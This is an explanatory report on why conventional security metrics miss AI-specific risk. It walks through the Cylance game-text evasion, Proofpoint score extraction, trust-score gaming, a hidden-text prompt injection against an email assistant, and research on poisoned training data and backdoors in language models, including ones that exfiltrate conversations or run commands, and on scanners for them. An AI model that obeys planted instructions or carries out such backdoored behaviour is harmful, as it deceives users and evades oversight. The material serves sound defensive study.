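# Measuring AI-specific risk within conventional security programmes

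## What security programmes measure and what those measures assume

A security programme is the people, tools and rules an organisation uses to protect its computers and data. Its managers report to directors, auditors and insurers largely in figures, many of which measure routine work, such as how fast staff install software fixes, how many machines run antivirus software and how soon somebody notices an intrusion. As organisations hand more decisions to AI systems, some security practitioners now doubt that these figures still track the danger. An attacker can target a decision by tampering with the model that produces it or by planting content in its input, without exploiting an unpatched machine.

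A hypothetical bank runs a fraud model that scores every card payment from 0 to 1, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.8. A malware detector on staff computers, also a trained model, scores program files and stops the ones that look malicious. An email assistant reads incoming mail, summarises it for staff and drafts replies. Each quarter the head of security shows the board three numbers: staff installed 97% of patches within 14 days, antivirus coverage is 99%, and the mean time to detect an incident is six hours.

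### The three figures

A patch is a vendor's fix for a flaw in its software, and patch cadence is how quickly and regularly an organisation installs fixes for known flaws. The bank reports it as a percentage:

*patches installed within 14 days of release ÷ patches due for installation × 100*

The 14 days match a British rule. *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's minimum requirements for a security certificate. An organisation must install an update within 14 days if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high-risk, if the flaw scores 7 or more on CVSS (a common severity scale from 0 to 10), or if the vendor gives no severity. The two questions about this deadline become "auto-fail" from April 2026, according to *Important Update* from IASME, the company that runs the certification. Other organisations prefer an average delay. The Center for Internet Security's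 *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009) calculates it by adding up the hours between each patch's release and its installation, then dividing by the number of completed patches. About a hundred industry experts agreed on this formula.

Both versions are useful because attackers move quickly once a flaw becomes known. Each day of delay leaves a machine open to an attack that the vendor's existing fix would prevent.

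These measures also omit important information, even for ordinary software. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example in its 2022 guide to patching of an organisation that leaves 10% of its assets unpatched. This may be a major problem if those are its most important machines, or a good use of effort if they are its least important. NIST therefore recommends splitting the figure by the importance of the machine and of the flaw. Counting rules can also raise the score. *CIS Control 7*, the Center for Internet Security's guide to managing software flaws, counts an out-of-date program as up to date if someone has documented an exception for it. A computer with 100 programs, of which 94 are current and three have a documented exception, therefore scores 97%.

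Better counting would fix those defects, but not the deeper assumption that flaws are discrete, listed and fixable. Before a patch can appear in the bank's percentage, somebody must have found the flaw, described it (usually as a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws) and written the fix. NCSC's stated aim is likewise that devices should not be vulnerable to known issues for which fixes are available. The Center for Internet Security acknowledges that defenders may always face some flaws they cannot remedy. In ordinary software, someone often eventually reports the flaw and the vendor repairs it. It is less clear that a fault in a trained model is ever listed and fixed in this way.

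Antivirus coverage is the share of an organisation's machines that run working malware protection. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Control 10* sets out the count. Staff list the machines able to run anti-malware software, find those with an authorised product installed, check the product's settings against the organisation's standard, and then divide:

*machines with an authorised, properly configured product ÷ machines able to run one × 100*

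If the bank has 5,000 such machines and 4,950 pass, coverage is 99%. The exercise earns its keep by naming the other 50, since one unprotected laptop may be all that an intruder needs. (Machines that cannot run the software drop out of the sum altogether.)

The calculation does not, however, test the detector on malicious files. The same guide has a separate measure for behaviour-based products, which watch what a program does, but it also counts installations. Both measures assume that malicious files and behaviour can be recognised and that the detector classifies them correctly. If the detector on all 4,950 machines began to pass every file it checked, coverage would still be 99%.

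Mean time to detect is the average time between the start of a security incident and its discovery. The Center for Internet Security gives this formula:

*sum of (time of discovery − time of occurrence) ÷ number of incidents*

The bank's six hours is the average for three incidents that took 2, 4 and 12 hours to find. This measure matters because an intruder with more time can generally do more damage, and a rise in the average can be a sign to managers that monitoring has slipped.

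The measure depends on an incident having a start and leaving an alert or other trace that leads someone to open a record. The 2009 definition explicitly assumes "that incidents are, in fact, detected and reported". Under that definition, staff who cannot determine the start should enter the latest time at which the incident could have begun, which can only shorten the result. An incident that nobody finds is left out of both the sum and the count, so if the bank missed a fourth incident last quarter, the figure is still six hours.

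### Activity, effectiveness and impact

Security specialists have long known that a programme can be busy without being effective. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's guidance on choosing security measures, sorts them into four types. Implementation measures record activity, meaning how far an organisation has put its controls (the safeguards it has committed to) in place. Effectiveness measures record whether the controls work and produce the intended results. Efficiency measures record timeliness, and impact measures record what security does for the organisation's mission, including its effects on costs, fines and public trust.

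Their example of an implementation measure is the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches, so the bank's 97% measures activity, as does antivirus coverage. Time to detect mainly measures efficiency. It is closer to an outcome measure than the other two, but it covers only incidents that somebody found.

The bank reports neither the effectiveness nor the impact of its malware detector. Effectiveness would be the share of malicious files reaching the bank's machines that the detector stopped, and impact would be the money and working time lost to the files it missed. The bank would struggle to calculate effectiveness because nobody has a full list of the malicious files that arrived, so it would have to run tests with its own files. Tests can also mislead. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a badly designed phishing exercise, in which staff do well against fake emails that no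 competent attacker would send.

The guide also advises organisations to ask first which property of an asset needs protecting. It gives the example of a domain name registry, the directory that turns web addresses into machine addresses, and says that measuring its confidentiality is not useful because its entries need to be correct and available. By the same reasoning, the bank's fraud model needs to produce correct scores, even when a thief is trying to distort them, and none of the three figures on the board's page measures whether it does.

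### Why a model is unlike a program

A conventional fraud filter is code that a person wrote. One line might hold any payment above £5,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped. A reviewer can read that line, see that the limit is too high and change it without altering the rest of the program.

A trained model has no such line. It has a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. A toy version of the bank's model might look at only two things, the amount of a payment in thousands of pounds (*a*) and whether the country is new for that customer (*c*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). It computes

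*z = w₁a + w₂c + b*, and then *score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

where *w₁*, *w₂* and *b* are the weights and the second step squeezes any result into the range from 0 to 1. Say the weights currently stand at 0.5, 1.5 and −3. A £2,000 payment from a new country gives *z* = −0.5 and a score of 0.38. The bank's records show that this payment was in fact fraud, so the score should have been close to 1. The training software now shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score, and by more where the input was larger. With a step size of 0.1 the weights become about 0.62, 1.56 and −2.94, and the same payment scores 0.47. The software repeats this over a great many past payments, fraudulent and honest, until the scores fit the records well. Nobody has written a rule about £2,000 or about new countries. Whatever rule there is came out of the data.

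A patient reader could work out what a model with three weights does, but large models, such as the language model inside the email assistant, have billions. Each weight affects the answers to many unrelated inputs, and no single place in the file holds the rule for a given case. People therefore learn how the model behaves mostly by trying inputs on it, and the results cover only the inputs they tried. The usual remedy for a fault is more training, which changes many weights at once and can change answers to other inputs. Such faults fit badly into a catalogue of discrete, fixable flaws.

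### What an attacker can do to the bank's AI

Three terms cover the risks that the board's figures may miss. They overlap, since one attack can involve all of them.

Model integrity is the property that a model is the one its owner approved and behaves as approved, free of unauthorised influence. It is wider than file integrity, which means only that the model's stored files have not changed since approval. Organisations check file integrity with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose a dishonest contractor adds a few hundred false records to the fraud model's training data, all marked honest and all carrying the same unusual merchant reference. The model learns to approve payments with that reference. The bank tests the model, finds nothing wrong, approves it and stores its checksum. Every later check will match, because the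 contractor's influence was in the file before the bank computed the checksum. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Labs in the United States, accordingly recommends checksums or digital signatures for models that come from outside, and lists the search for hidden behaviour as an additional task.

A trust score is a number that an automated system uses to decide whether to allow a file, message, user, device or transaction. Fraud models and malware detectors both produce one, and some access systems work similarly. NCSC describes network designs that verify each request by building up confidence from signals such as the user's authentication and the health of the device. Trust-score resilience is how well such a score stays correct when someone is trying to change it. For example, a thief with a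 stolen card might spend three weeks buying groceries and train tickets near the victim's home so that a large purchase at the end looks like it came from a regular customer. The thief can do this without breaking into any system, while the model works as its builders intended.

An accuracy figure for the fraud model would not show how resilient its score is to attack. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that statistics from past data work fairly well for accidents, which happen at roughly stable rates. But an attacker chooses the input, and one who controls what triggers a failure can cause it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times. They conclude that security requires attention to the worst case. A bank that knows its model was right about 99.9% of last year's payments still knows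 little about how the model would perform in that case.

Decision manipulation means changing what an AI system decides or does by influencing what it reads, remembers or has learned from. An attack on the email assistant could be as simple as a message that appears to come from a supplier, with a sentence in small, pale type telling any AI reader to report that the supplier's new account details have been confirmed. The assistant repeats this claim in its summary, and a clerk pays the wrong account.

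Smith and Ingram describe attackers moving from conventional aims, such as gaining higher privileges on a machine and using it to reach others, towards manipulating an AI system's output. An attacker might slow the system down, overwhelm its operators with false alarms or make it less accurate. Smith and Ingram write that traditional security assessments often fail to address these risks.

### The complaint about dashboards, and the reply

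In a 2026 column for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, the security manager Ali Nouman describes dashboards that show improving patch rates, contained incidents and met compliance dates even as the organisation's exposure grows. Nouman argues that such reporting measures activity and assumes a stable set of machines and human attackers, when what is now at risk is the behaviour of models, the history of their data and the decisions they make unsupervised. Nouman wants boards to look instead at measures of exposure, such as the share of AI use that the organisation can see.

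The column argues from experience and cites no incident in which an organisation had good figures while its model was compromised. It also groups several different concerns together. Staff using AI tools without approval and criminals using AI to work faster are real problems, but an organisation could suffer from both without anyone interfering with its own models. Liam Cleary, a consultant writing in TechTarget's *Why AI forces security-first governance*, gives a more specific example, in which a system that ranks customer enquiries passes its security reviews and then drifts as customers change, until some of them wait far too long and managers can find no single failure to blame. The example involves no attacker, but it shows that an AI system can go wrong while every conventional indicator is in order. An attacker who wanted the same result could go undetected by the same indicators.

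An AI system is mostly ordinary software. A model is stored in a file, a program loads it, and both run on a server with an operating system and user accounts, any of which an intruder can attack by conventional means. Smith and Ingram supply much of the evidence. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models exploited a storage format that lets code run when a file is opened. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and the package copied user names and system files from the machines that installed it. LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software, had a flaw that let an attacker run code of their choice. That flaw has a CVE number, and patch cadence is a sensible way to track whether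 a bank has dealt with it. Smith and Ingram add that, for an attacker who already has access to the system, such methods are often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that are common in the academic literature.

This counts against replacing the old metrics, which is the strong form of Nouman's complaint. A bank that stopped counting patches in order to watch its models would leave those models on servers that are easy to break into. Schroeder and colleagues say that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, and Cleary, though alarmed about drift, thinks that security teams' existing work on identity, access, monitoring and response extends naturally to AI. The old measures are therefore necessary, but it is still disputed whether they are sufficient, and in particular whether the figures of 97%, 99% and six hours would change in a quarter when someone had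 compromised the fraud model, the malware detector or the email assistant.

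## A malware detector whose score could be changed: Cylance, 2019

On 18 July 2019 two researchers in Sydney published a way to make a well-known antivirus product accept most of the malware it would otherwise have blocked. They copied text from a computer game and added it to the end of each malicious file, without changing the malicious code.

The product was CylancePROTECT, from Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year for $1.4 billion. Older antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns that analysts have taken from known malware, so it needs a steady supply of new signatures. Cylance relied mainly on a trained model instead. In Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said the model was trained on about a billion files and retrained about every six months. In a test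 that Cylance paid for, its 2015 software caught malware variants that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

### How game text changed the score

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product to see how it classified files. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product scored each program file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The software first measured properties of the file, such as its timestamp and number of sections, and turned them into 7,000 numbers, called features. The model used stored weights to combine these into 256 new numbers, those into another 256, and those into a single score. The bank's toy fraud model does the same on a tiny scale, and in both, enough evidence on one side can cancel the evidence on the other.

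Many of the features depended on which pieces of text the file contained. Programs contain text such as menu labels and error messages, and some of it was evidently associated with harmless software in Cylance's training data. But text is the easiest part of a file for a malware author to change. Text added after the end of a program never runs, so the malware works exactly as before. Changing the number of sections, by contrast, takes work specific to each file.

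The researchers still needed to know which text would raise a file's score. They found that Cylance kept a short list of exceptions, which could overrule the score for files that closely resembled certain known programs. One of those programs was a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance's product had wrongly flagged the game as malware, and that the company had retrained the model in a way that raised the scores of similar files. Adding text from the game to Mimikatz, a hacking tool, raised its score from −852 to 999. Vice reports that the score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

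### How often it worked

All ten programs on the Center for Internet Security's list of top malware for May 2019 got past the detector with the added text. Skylight Cyber then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. Their average score rose from −920 to 630, and about 84% passed. Adding the same text several times raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered files on virtual machines protected by the product to see whether it would recognise the malware by its behaviour, and it did not. Permeh told Vice that the product also had signatures and hand-written rules, but that the model took precedence.

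Cylance's internal tests found a lower success rate of 50%, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC gives no details of those tests and did not think the gap mattered much, since an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Neither its notice nor CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), the US government's alert, reports any criminal use of the method, so the evidence concerns what an attacker could have done.

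The effect on the bank would depend on how many attackers bothered. Its antivirus coverage is 99%. Suppose the detector normally recognises 95% of malicious files, and that these files land on machines at random. The share the bank stops is

*coverage × detection rate = 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94*

If attackers alter their files and detection falls to 15%, roughly what Skylight Cyber found, the product is 0.99 × 0.15 ≈ 0.15. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the bank then stops about 150, compared with about 940 in the first case. Putting antivirus on its last 50 machines would stop one or two more. With coverage still at 99%, the bank would stop about 74% of files if attackers altered only a quarter of them and detection of those fell to 15%. If attackers altered all the files but detection matched Cylance's own success rate, it would stop about half.

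### The fix and its limits

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) quickly confirmed that the technique could bypass the product's anti-malware component and promised an automatic fix. On 21 July the company said that the bypass worked only in certain circumstances. Its engineers had added checks for feature tampering, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

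It is unclear how much the patch achieved. CERT/CC expected it to stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT/CC inferred this from image recognition, where researchers had deceived similar models, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made deception harder. In September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing firm SE Labs, at the company's request, had altered common malware using Skylight Cyber's technique and some others, and that the updated product caught every variation. The announcement does not give the number of files. The same month, Skylight Cyber wrote that the original trick still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business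 edition. The two reports can both be true, since SE Labs tested the business edition.

Ashkenazy had predicted a slow repair, explaining in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that a vendor can send out a new signature quickly but would have to choose different features, retrain the model and validate it again to remove the bias. The bias was also useful because it kept the product from blocking games. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. Cylance had a fix within days, which supports Permeh's view on speed but does not show that the bias was gone.

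SearchSecurity also asked why the researchers had not warned Cylance before publishing. They replied that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". A security programme that measures risk by counting patches could therefore miss this kind of weakness.

### Proofpoint: copying a scorer from its scores

Cylance shipped its model to customers, so Skylight Cyber could reverse-engineer it. An attacker may not need the model if its scores are exposed. A product from Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines sent with an email. When somebody wrote to a nonexistent address, some customers' servers sent back a bounce message that included the scores.

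Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released the code they had used to gather scored messages and train a copycat model on them. They could study the copy for as long as they liked to learn what improved an email's score. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they then used what they learned to get messages past the live system. NVD, the US government's vulnerability catalogue, lists the weakness in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020).

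Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the flaw's severity. The copied score was an interim value from a spam engine that did not block malware, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. These are good reasons to think the damage was small for this product, but the same method could still work against other scorers that show their results to outsiders. Proofpoint recommended changing a setting so that mail to invalid addresses no longer produced bounces. Customers could also turn off the score header.

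### Trust scores that control access

Some organisations use a similar calculation to decide who may open a file or log in to a system. In a zero-trust network, users are not trusted just because they are already inside, and the system evaluates each request afresh. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls this evaluation procedure the trust algorithm. The document is still current guidance, and for a later practice guide NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 systems on its principles.

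The algorithm uses signals about the user, the device and the resource, and an intruder with a stolen password could influence several of them.

| Signal | What an intruder might do |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Log in during office hours |
| Location | Connect through a machine near the victim |
| Device health and patch level | Work from the victim's own computer, or falsify what its software reports |
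| Past behaviour | Stay close to the victim's usual requests |
| Threat feeds | Use addresses and tools that nobody has listed yet |
| The user's role and the resource's rules | Little, without first breaking into the systems that store them |

Because patch level is one of the signals in the bank's trust score, good patching raises the score of every laptop, including one that an intruder controls.

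How much the intruder gains depends on how the algorithm combines the signals. NIST distinguishes a criteria-based version, in which a request must meet every condition, from a score-based version, which weights the signals and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. Say the bank gives 40 points for a correct login, 25 for a healthy device, 20 for a familiar location and 15 for normal hours and behaviour, and requires more than 70. An intruder who logs in at midnight from an unhealthy laptop abroad gets 40 points and is refused. If the same intruder connects through a machine in the victim's city at 11 in the morning, the total rises to 75 and the bank grants access, although the laptop is still unhealthy. The criteria-based version would have refused the request because of the laptop alone. Cylance's model had the same weakness as the score-based version, because harmless traits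 could offset malicious ones.

NIST prefers algorithms that also consider a user's recent history. In its example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and a jump past 100 could raise an alert. An intruder can still steal 3,000 records by taking 30 a day, but this takes 100 days, which gives the bank more than three months to notice.

### Measuring how well a score holds up

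The most direct measure of trust-score resilience is the evasion rate, the share of malicious files that a detector catches in their original form but misses once an attacker has altered them:

*altered files missed ÷ files caught before alteration × 100*

The tester has to set the false-alarm rate first, because a detector that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero. Testers commonly set the threshold so that the detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that two detectors with the same false-alarm rate still catch different malware, so their evasion rates cover different files. Suppose detector A catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 95 of those past it, while detector B catches only the 600 most obvious and the attack gets 30 past it. B has the better evasion rate, 5% against 10%, but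 it stops 570 of the altered files and A stops 855. The paper's remedy is to compare detectors only on malware that all of them catch.

Another measure is the smallest change that flips a verdict, which indicates the attacker's effort. In the toy fraud model after its training step, the weights are 0.62, 1.56 and −2.94, and the bank's threshold is 0.8. A £5,000 payment from a new country gives *z* = 1.72 and a score of 0.85, so the bank blocks it. To score below 0.8, the thief needs *z* below about 1.39, which means cutting the payment by about £540, to about £4,460. For program files, the change is measured in bytes. Skylight Cyber started with about 5 MB of game text and cut it to 60 KB, which still bypassed the detector, so the smallest change for those files was 60 KB or less.

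Margin, the distance between a score and the threshold, is much easier to calculate. It is 0.05 for the £5,000 payment, and the bank could work it out for every payment without staging an attack. A cluster of payments just under 0.8 might mean that somebody is probing the limit. But a wide margin is weak evidence of resilience. WannaCry started with the most malicious score possible on Cylance's scale and still ended at 545.

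### What has improved since 2019

Researchers can now compare detectors on these measures far better than in 2019. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 malware detectors on the same data and attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 malicious files. Their robustness score combines the evasion rate with the size of the change. They plot the share of altered files that a detector still catches against the number of bytes the attacker changed, then scale the area under the curve to between 0 and 1.

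MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, scored 0.99 for ordinary performance and 0.18 for robustness. EMBER GBDT, which uses decision trees and features chosen by human experts, scored 0.99 and 0.80. A buyer who looked only at the ordinary test would have no reason to prefer one to the other. (Cylance's model used designed features too, so presumably it matters a great deal which features the designers pick.)

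Some of the robustness measured in this benchmark may be accidental. A network called BBDNN scored 0.79, but it reads only about the first 100 KB of a file, and the attacks probably added much of their content beyond that point. Variants of BBDNN with mathematical guarantees against small changes scored 0.62 or lower. The benchmark covers only detectors that inspect a file without running it and were trained on files from 2017 or earlier.

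Skylight Cyber recommended backing up the model with older techniques, and commercial products now commonly do this. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It checks signatures first, then uses one model to inspect the file and another to analyse its behaviour as it runs. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often. Letting the early layers classify more files saved computing time but made the system easier to evade, so a vendor has a commercial reason to accept some weakness.

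A more fundamental fix would stop harmless traits from cancelling malicious ones. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes detectors that first process a file's features and then apply a function whose output never falls when its inputs rise. If adding material to a file can never lower those inputs, adding game text cannot make the file look safer. The guarantee holds only if the first step accounts for every change an attacker might make. The paper calls ERDALT, its method for training such detectors, "empirically robust", which is a weaker claim than proven robustness.

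Attackers may also be able to tell when an email filter is inspecting a message. Chand and colleagues (2025) used email tracking techniques to recognise major email providers' anti-phishing systems by their distinctive behaviour, and then evaded them.

Customers see little of this progress. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues point out that public antivirus tests report detection rates and false alarms but not robustness. Proofpoint's public summary of its detection models (2026) describes checking each new model against labelled data, running it alongside the live one and retraining on mistakes that analysts have confirmed. These precautions are sensible, and frequent retraining should reduce how long any one trick works, but the summary gives no evasion rate.

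### Would the bank's figures have moved?

If the bank had been running Cylance's product in July 2019 and an intruder had used the game text, antivirus coverage would have stayed at 99%, because the same 4,950 machines would still have had an authorised, properly configured product.

The bank's patch cadence would have stayed at 97% or risen slightly. No fix was available until 21 July, so the bank could not have been late installing one, and CERT/CC's notice lists no CVE number for the flaw. The update then installed automatically on machines connected to Cylance's service, so if the bank counted it at all, it counted as a patch installed on time. The Proofpoint flaw had a CVE number, but the remedy was to change a setting, which a count of installed patches leaves out.

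Of the three measures, only mean time to detect could have got worse. The detector raises no alert for a file it accepts, so the average would have stayed at six hours unless something else, such as a monitor on the bank's network, had caught the intruder later.

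## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Skylight Cyber changed the files that Cylance's model scored, but not the model. An attacker who can reach the training data can change the model itself before anyone uses it, by planting material that makes the trained model misbehave. This is called data poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in an email or an unusual merchant reference on a card payment.

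Early research mostly had the cruder goal of making a model less accurate overall. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, as the bank's fraud model does. Most of these attacks had that goal, and pursued it by, for instance, switching the labels on training records. In one experiment, a single planted example raised a handwriting classifier's error rate to between 15% and 20%. An owner who tests the model's accuracy will notice that much damage, but the same test misses a backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy until its trigger appears.

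### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a poisoner must control some fixed percentage of a large language model's training text. Researchers used to assume so, which was reassuring because these models learn from so much of the public web that even 0.1% is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant.

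Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

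Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code usually needs further training before it can be measured reliably.

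The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

*perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)*

Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities of the *n* tokens, in order. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the two sets of output. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

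A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor any model reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

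Experiments that needed less compute gave similar results. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, with poisoned examples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a job. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

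Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents in larger training sets. If so, attackers would need about the same effort to poison a larger model, and they would have more public text in which to hide the documents.

The team do not know whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil than gibberish. They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

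An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data does not have that difficulty. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that attackers could take over. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100. The bank's email assistant is exposed to this attack if an outside contractor supplies its fine-tuning examples. The bank can infer little about its fraud model from the figure of 250, since none of these experiments involved a payment scorer.

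### Backdoors that survived safety training

An owner who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this on language models they had built with backdoors. They applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors could persist through all of it, according to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

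That is one reason retraining is a poor substitute for a patch. It does not show whether the gibberish backdoor would survive retraining, though. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team inserted its backdoors after the initial training, and they describe the evidence on persistence as inconclusive.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

If retraining may fail, somebody has to find the backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger or what it does. Microsoft (2026) published a scanner in February that relies on three regularities in backdoored language models:

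- When the trigger appears, the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- The model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples. Prompting it with the special markers that structure a chat can make it output pieces of them, including the trigger.
- An incomplete trigger often works, so the searcher does not need the exact text.

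The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one against these patterns and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access to a model cannot use it.

AI News reported that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner did less well on six models that wrote insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

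Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The backdoors in that test were also fairly easy cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a different sort of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The comparison is not exact, because this was one model and Microsoft's scanner prompts with chat markers. Still, a trigger with no fixed wording may be much harder to extract.

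A backdoor can be triggered by the length of an input, regardless of its wording, as *MetaBackdoor* (2026) demonstrates. BAIT, an existing scanner, missed the paper's backdoored models, though it raised no false alarms on the clean ones. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that the attack needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, and that about 40% of attempts still worked after substantial retraining on another task. In one demonstration, the model tried to email out the whole conversation in 75% of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens. If the bank's email assistant had such a backdoor, a long complaint from an innocent customer could trigger it.

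A scan can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that stays inactive until the buyer adapts the model to a new task. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model; afterwards, it worked about 99% of the time. Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, flagged none of the six poisoned models.

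Detectors work better when they have access to what changed in a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It caught every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six. They had measured the original false-alarm rate on models that all shared one training recipe, and a bank's suppliers will not all use the same recipe.

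In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that an attacker could plant a backdoor without training the model. Its researchers edited fewer than ten neurons, small units inside the model, so that a trigger as ordinary as a change of date could make an agent (an AI system that acts through tools and accounts) run the attacker's command. Advanced AI agents could find the edits when asked to look. However, Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

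Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost for these AI auditors. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the auditors would catch an attacker who set out to evade them. His objection is fair and applies to most of the results above.

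Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a test model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The classifiers worked even when their builders did not know the trigger, but again only on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

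### What a hash, a signature and a bill of materials prove

Comparing weights with the originals requires knowing which file is the original. Three kinds of record help identify it, and suppliers sometimes offer these records as evidence that a model is safe.

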